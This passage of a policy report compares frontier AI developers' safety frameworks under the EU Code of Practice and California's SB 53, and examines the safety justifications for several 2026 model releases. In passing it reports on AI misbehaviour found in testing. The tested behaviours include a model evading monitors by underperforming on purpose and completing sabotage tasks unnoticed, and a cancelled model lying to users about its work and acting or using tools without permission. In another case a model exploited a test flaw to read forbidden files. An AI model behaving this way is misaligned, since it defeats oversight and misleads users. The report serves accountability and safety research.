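The Future of Life Institute made a more direct comparison, between the Code's measures and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions up to September 2025. For Measure 4.1, on acceptance criteria, it found mostly qualitative thresholds and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they chose theirs. xAI had numerical thresholds but had not connected them to any particular scenario or safeguard. So even if the Code's drafters took the idea of thresholds from industry, they asked for more justification than the leading companies had published.

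### Release rules at other developers

The current rules are easier to compare side by side.

| Developer | Signed the safety chapter? | When it may release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (April 2026) | No | If the model "could not substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, or if validated safeguards reduce the risk to that level |
| xAI (June 2026) | Yes | If it determines that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable |
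| Microsoft (February 2026) | Yes | If it rates the model's risk low or medium, after safeguards where needed |
| Amazon (version listed by METR in December 2025) | Yes | If evaluations do not show that the model has reached a critical threshold, or if safeguards are adequate |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No published framework by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No | The Future of Life Institute found no published framework in 2025 |

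Meta refused to sign the Code, but Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to an affirmative safety justification than some signatories' frameworks do. Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" in connection with each frontier release. The report will give Meta's evaluation results, justify the risk level Meta assigned, explain why Meta deployed the model and, if the model needed safeguards, provide evidence that they are adequate. The Code would let Meta share most of this argument only with the AI Office. The words "as appropriate" in the list of releases that need a report weaken Meta's promise slightly.

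Meta also lowered the threshold for requiring safeguards. Under version 1.1, its most serious threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched an existing one might not meet it. In the new version, it is usually enough that the model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Meta still makes some comparison with existing tools, since it covers only outcomes that people could not already bring about without general-purpose AI.

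Meta's new text treats doubtful evidence inconsistently. Its table of thresholds allows unrestricted release only if a model "could not" substantially contribute to a scenario, which is rule-out wording. Its introduction applies safeguards where evaluations "indicate that a model would" contribute, which is closer to rule-in wording. The developer in the worked example, whose model scored 42% and might later reach 57%, could release it under the introduction but probably not under the table.

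Meta also removed the words "stop development" from its framework, a change that is easy to misread. In version 1.1, it promised to stop if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. The new version omits those words from an otherwise similar sentence, but elsewhere in it Meta promises to continue developing such a model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. The promise to stop is less prominent, but Meta now has a heavier burden of proof because it needs evidence to continue, whereas before it had to stop only if it found that the risk could not be reduced.

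Microsoft changed its rules less. It rates each risk low, medium, high or critical, and retests a model rated high or critical after adding safeguards. It will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, but METR had already recorded such a promise in the earlier version. The main additions in 2026 are two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The contents page of the first version, from February 2025, lists thresholds only for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

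Amazon signed the Code, but its framework has the rule-in wording described earlier. The company tries to find the outer limit of what a model can do, which makes a false negative less likely. But it could still release the 42% model in the worked example if it found no way to raise the score above 50% in its own tests. Amazon may have a stricter unpublished framework for the AI Office.

The same may be true of Mistral AI, the leading European developer. It signed the Code, but Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that had not published a framework, so a comparison of published frameworks cannot show what Mistral has promised regulators.

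The leading Chinese developers provide even less evidence for comparison. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which signed the Seoul commitments, has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Z.ai has not published a framework, so outsiders cannot see where that threshold is or whether the company would release the model anyway.

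### Did signatories move further?

Companies' changes to their release rules do not closely match whether they signed the EU Code of Practice. xAI signed and strengthened its rule considerably. Amazon signed but had made no visible change by December 2025, and Microsoft signed but kept much the same rule. Meta did not sign, but it tightened its threshold and promised to publish more of its reasoning than the Code requires.

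Broader measures of safety give no better support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers research, governance and other practices as well as frameworks. Anthropic came first again, but Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral AI came last. The three failing grades went to xAI and Mistral AI, which had signed the Code's safety chapter, and to DeepSeek, which had not. xAI's new framework took effect only shortly before the index was published, so its fall mostly reflects earlier conduct.

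Each company's additions to its documents match the rules that apply to it. The clearest difference between signatories of the Code and Meta is in the risks they list. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the Code, issued new documents after it appeared, and now address harmful manipulation in at least one of them. Meta's revision added loss of control, which the Code and SB 53 both cover, but left out manipulation, which only the Code covers. Several of Meta's other promises resemble duties under SB 53, including summaries of internal risks for the authorities, explanations of redactions and a protected way for employees to report violations.

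This is suggestive, but six companies cannot prove much. If signing made no difference and one of the six was going to leave out manipulation anyway, there would be a one-in-six chance that it was Meta. Meta may also have its own reason to leave it out, since it runs large social networks. Nvidia, which did not sign the Code, listed persuasion and manipulation among its possible risks in an earlier framework.

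Meta is also a poor stand-in for a company that faces no regulation. It has to comply with SB 53, and because it did not sign the Code, it must find another way to show the European Commission that it meets the AI Act, which could include publishing detailed reports. The Chinese developers are further from Californian and European enforcement, but they differ from the American companies in so many other ways that their lack of frameworks is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. Mistral AI, which is based in the EU, had not published a framework either.

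The evidence that the Code had an effect is therefore strongest for coverage of risks and, in xAI's case, for the release rule. For SB 53, it is strongest for separate compliance documents and reporting duties. Neither rule clearly explains why some companies now publicly justify more of their releases.

### Other explanations for the changes

Better models could have led companies to write about residual risk even without regulation. While a model is clearly weak, its developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Once tests can no longer rule that capability out, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI could not always do so either. Meta's reference to more advanced models also fits this explanation, which would account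 for similar changes at companies that had signed the Code and companies that had not.

More capable models can also give companies a reason to relax their rules. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities. They do not show that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason, but the order of events suggests a cause at least as strongly as the dates of any law do.

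Competition also gives companies reasons to be both less and more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all left themselves room to consider less careful rivals when they decide what to do. The pressure to weaken a promise grows if a company would lose its position by pausing, and neither SB 53 nor the Code removes that pressure when a rival is outside its scope. But companies also compete for customers and staff who care about safety, and a published ranking may embarrass a company that does badly. This may have contributed to Meta's improvement, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

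The US government also influenced model releases in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

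Under Seoul, the Code and SB 53, a company does not have to persuade anyone outside it before releasing a model. A government that can have a model withdrawn gives the company a strong reason to persuade officials first, whatever the company's framework says. For the reading test, this matters more than many changes in wording. But the public cannot tell what argument would satisfy those officials. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not disclose details of its arrangements.

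Federal action cannot explain most of the framework changes, because it came too late. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all published their 2026 versions before the federal order in June, and Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause. xAI published its new framework a few weeks after the order, but the wording clearly draws on European regulation. Federal pressure is more likely to affect when and on what terms companies release models, which they can change without editing their frameworks.

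## Checking whether written justifications decide releases

A company could follow every step in its framework and still write the justification after deciding to launch. Outsiders can't watch the decision, but they can compare what a company published about a release with the dates and the framework in force at the time. September 2026 is a good month to examine because Anthropic and OpenAI each released their most capable public model in the first week, and OpenAI cancelled a release over test results at the end of the month.

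### How to check a release

The first step is to identify which model the company released, when, and to whom. Who gets access matters because some frameworks have different rules for a limited preview and a general launch.

The next step is to find the argument, which is usually in the system card. SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report there, so there may be no separate document called a transparency report. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses the name "Safety and Security Model Report" for both the EU's confidential document and California's public one.

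The next step is to check the dates. A system card that appears on launch day doesn't show when the company finished the argument or whether anyone could still have rejected it. A change that the company made before launch because of its tests, such as a delay, a pause in internal use or narrower access, is better evidence. Companies also edit system cards later, so it helps to look for a change log.

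Finally, readers can compare the card's conclusion with the framework. The card may argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, or only report that the model stayed below a threshold. Readers can also look for what result would have reversed the conclusion. If the card gives no such limit, they have only the company's word that the evidence was good enough.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
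|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released on 3 September 2026 | Released, with a card dated 1 September 2026 | Cancelled, as OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 |
| Published argument | System card, which summarizes an internal report on safeguards | System card, which updates the Risk Report of 14 August | Statements to the press |
| What the framework required | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and a written justification | Regular risk analysis, plus a separate one for a significantly more capable model | The same as for GPT-6 Astra, had OpenAI released it |
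| Conclusion | Safeguards are sufficient for cyberattacks and biology. AI self-improvement is below the threshold | Risk is "low" for misalignment and automated research. New biological weapons are below the threshold | The model fell short of OpenAI's standard |

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the pauses. OpenAI also restricted internal use at first and added alignment tests that could block it.

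Doubt about a threshold therefore changed OpenAI's actions well before the release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a model that "reaches" Critical, so OpenAI was stricter than its framework required.

By launch day, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version, which had stronger protections. The outside security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Because the threshold refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used that finding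 to argue that Astra was below it, but it didn't.

OpenAI then needed to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. If this account is accurate, a written argument contributed to the decision.

However, the published argument has no stated limit. For biological weapons, OpenAI reasons that one dangerous answer matters little because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. Refusals, blocks and bans make that help hard to get. The developer in the hypothetical Model Report used similar reasoning, but had to show how quickly it would close an attacker's account. OpenAI describes how it restricts and bans accounts but gives no figure for how quickly it does so. SecureBio, a biosecurity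 non-profit, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. Whether the 17.1% it didn't refuse is tolerable depends on how useful its answers were and how many an attacker could collect.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it addressed. These results are relevant evidence, but OpenAI does not estimate how likely each catastrophe remains or say what likelihood would have stopped the launch.

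For some risks, OpenAI reports only that Astra is below a threshold. It concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level for biology because the model fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. On one, which involves predicting how well altered viruses assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on the model's ability. The developer in the worked example added 15 points to its score to allow for this, but OpenAI adds no allowance, so readers can't tell how close to Critical Astra might be.

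OpenAI was more cautious about the lower High level. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused many questions. OpenAI recalculated the score as if every refusal were a correct answer, which raised it to 90%. Scores on three of the four tests at this level were above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High.

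The card's list of conclusions covers the Preparedness Framework's three categories: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It omits loss of control and harmful manipulation, although the framework OpenAI wrote for California and the EU covers both. The gap matters because Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Those results are relevant to whether Astra reached Tier 2 for loss of control, the tier for models that can reliably evade detection. Under the EU Code, OpenAI has to justify its conclusion on loss of control in the Model Report, which the public can't read.

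OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is evidence of improvement, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to explain how the tests related to the model's training and to say more about the tests' limits. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI had argued somewhat more confidently in the first version.

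### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both builds on the August Risk Report, which covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. The card has a section on changes to the report's core argument about alignment, so readers have to assess the two documents together.

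For misalignment and automated research, Anthropic estimates the risk as well as checking thresholds, and calls both risks "low". These estimates make the card closer to an affirmative safety justification than a list of test scores would be, but Anthropic does not explain in it why "low" risk is acceptable. In June, when it released Fable 5, Anthropic had rated alignment risk as "very low". The higher rating did not prevent the September release.

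Anthropic's conclusion about biological weapons depends on a threshold. The company judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Under version 2.2 of its policy, that uncertainty could have counted against the model.

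The most revealing result came from a harmful manipulation test, in which Anthropic measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The model scored in the range for the Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Its summary mentions no additional safeguard in response.

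Both objections to the test are reasonable. But OpenAI faced a similar problem in biology, where two of the three tests that Astra passed may also have become too easy, and it still treated the results as evidence of risk. That caution required little of OpenAI, which already had safeguards for the High level. Anthropic's model also went on sale with safeguards that the tested version lacked. Even so, Anthropic discounted doubtful evidence of risk while OpenAI acted on it, and neither company contradicted its published framework.

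The EU Code covers manipulation, so Anthropic's Model Report should explain why the risk was acceptable despite the inconclusive test.

### Comparisons with earlier models

A developer may also justify a release by comparing the model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This argument resembles the EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models.

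Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk. Opus 5 had not changed, but the judgement behind its release had become less certain. Anyone assessing this kind of justification should also check whether the company still believes what it wrote about the earlier model.

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its estimates of expected harm were "highly uncertain" because it had little historical or empirical data. It used them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserved attention. Because the threshold is based on harm, a statement that the model is below it is only as reliable as those estimates.

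### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

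Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release its newest AI model. The model had problems with deception and with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

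The "bar" was apparently an internal standard for alignment tests. As reported, Jain did not cite a clause in either of OpenAI's frameworks, a required score or a legal duty. The Preparedness Framework has no category for deception or unauthorized actions. In August, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of Astra models. It may have applied a similar check before the public launch, but it has not published a rule for this.

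The law could still have mattered, because OpenAI would have broken its governance framework, and probably SB 53, if it had judged the residual risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. But it could also have judged the same test results tolerable without obviously breaching either.

This is the best evidence of the year that safety tests can stop a finished model. It is weaker evidence that a written justification stopped this one, because OpenAI has not published one. Other factors may have made the decision easier. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the previous week, so it already had new products to sell. The company was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in.

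Comparison with a predecessor favoured caution here because it gave OpenAI a fixed standard, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet. The comparison would work less well if the predecessor had been unsafe, because a slightly safer model would pass.

Outsiders also mostly see justifications that succeeded, because a company that cancels a launch doesn't have to produce a transparency report under SB 53 or a Model Report under the Code. They can't calculate how often a company's review leads it to reject a model, or compare the evidence for a rejected model with the evidence for one that passed.

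### Enforcement so far

The Seoul commitments have no enforcement body, so critics have made their complaints in public. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document similar to a system card, in apparent breach of its promises. Google also would not say directly whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators, though even answering no would have been more in keeping with the Seoul text.

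The EU's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Officials can use such requests to get the evidence behind a Model Report, but a request is not a finding that a company broke the rules.

The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not applied safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI argued that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework, and ambiguous wording helps the developer in such cases. Only the attorney general can seek a fine over such an allegation.

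California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This sounds more like a negligence claim than a claim that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. If the court decides the case on that basis, it will have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. But the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so the case does not directly test a decision to release a model.

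### Who outside the company can test a justification

Independent evaluators have the best chance to influence a release because they can test the model beforehand. SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, including one trained not to refuse biological questions and others with safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the four firms that searched for jailbreaks could see which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. OpenAI also showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to a few trusted outsiders. This access let outsiders test capabilities and safeguards well, but OpenAI's leadership still decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

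Anthropic reports that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, for example, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated research. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it. The model's card shows that evaluators informed the launch decision, but not whether their findings changed it.

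Reviews of published reports usually come later, and what reviewers can check depends on the company's cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

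Reviewers without such access can verify less. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that verifiability "remains a challenge", including for several of the strongest benchmark results. Outsiders also could not run their own tests, because both models were offline at the time due to the June export controls.

Politicians can also question developers. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists points about security incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Casar asked which models and period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what the three incidents mean for the risk of a particular model.

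Auditors may soon join them. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline follows from voluntary commitments the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

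Those standards will largely determine how useful the auditors are. An audit of internal controls can show whether the right people received a safety argument before a launch and had the power to reject it, which outsiders can't see now. It would not necessarily show whether the argument was sound. The Illinois audits that start in 2028 have a similar limit.

### What stays hidden

The most important unpublished documents are the Model Reports that companies give the AI Office. A public system card may include much of the same evidence, but readers can't check whether it gives the same reasons.

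OpenAI's Safeguards Report is also internal. The company withholds details that could help attackers, and it left product names out of Astra's cyber results because the affected software might still be vulnerable. These security concerns are a good reason to hide an attack method but a weaker reason to hide the level of risk at which OpenAI would have refused to launch, which would probably help critics much more than attackers.

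Anthropic redacted both the title and contents of an appendix in its February Risk Report, so readers can't tell what subject it covers. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Even when Anthropic discloses every redaction, as it has had to since July, readers need someone with access to the full text to tell them whether the argument depends on what is missing.
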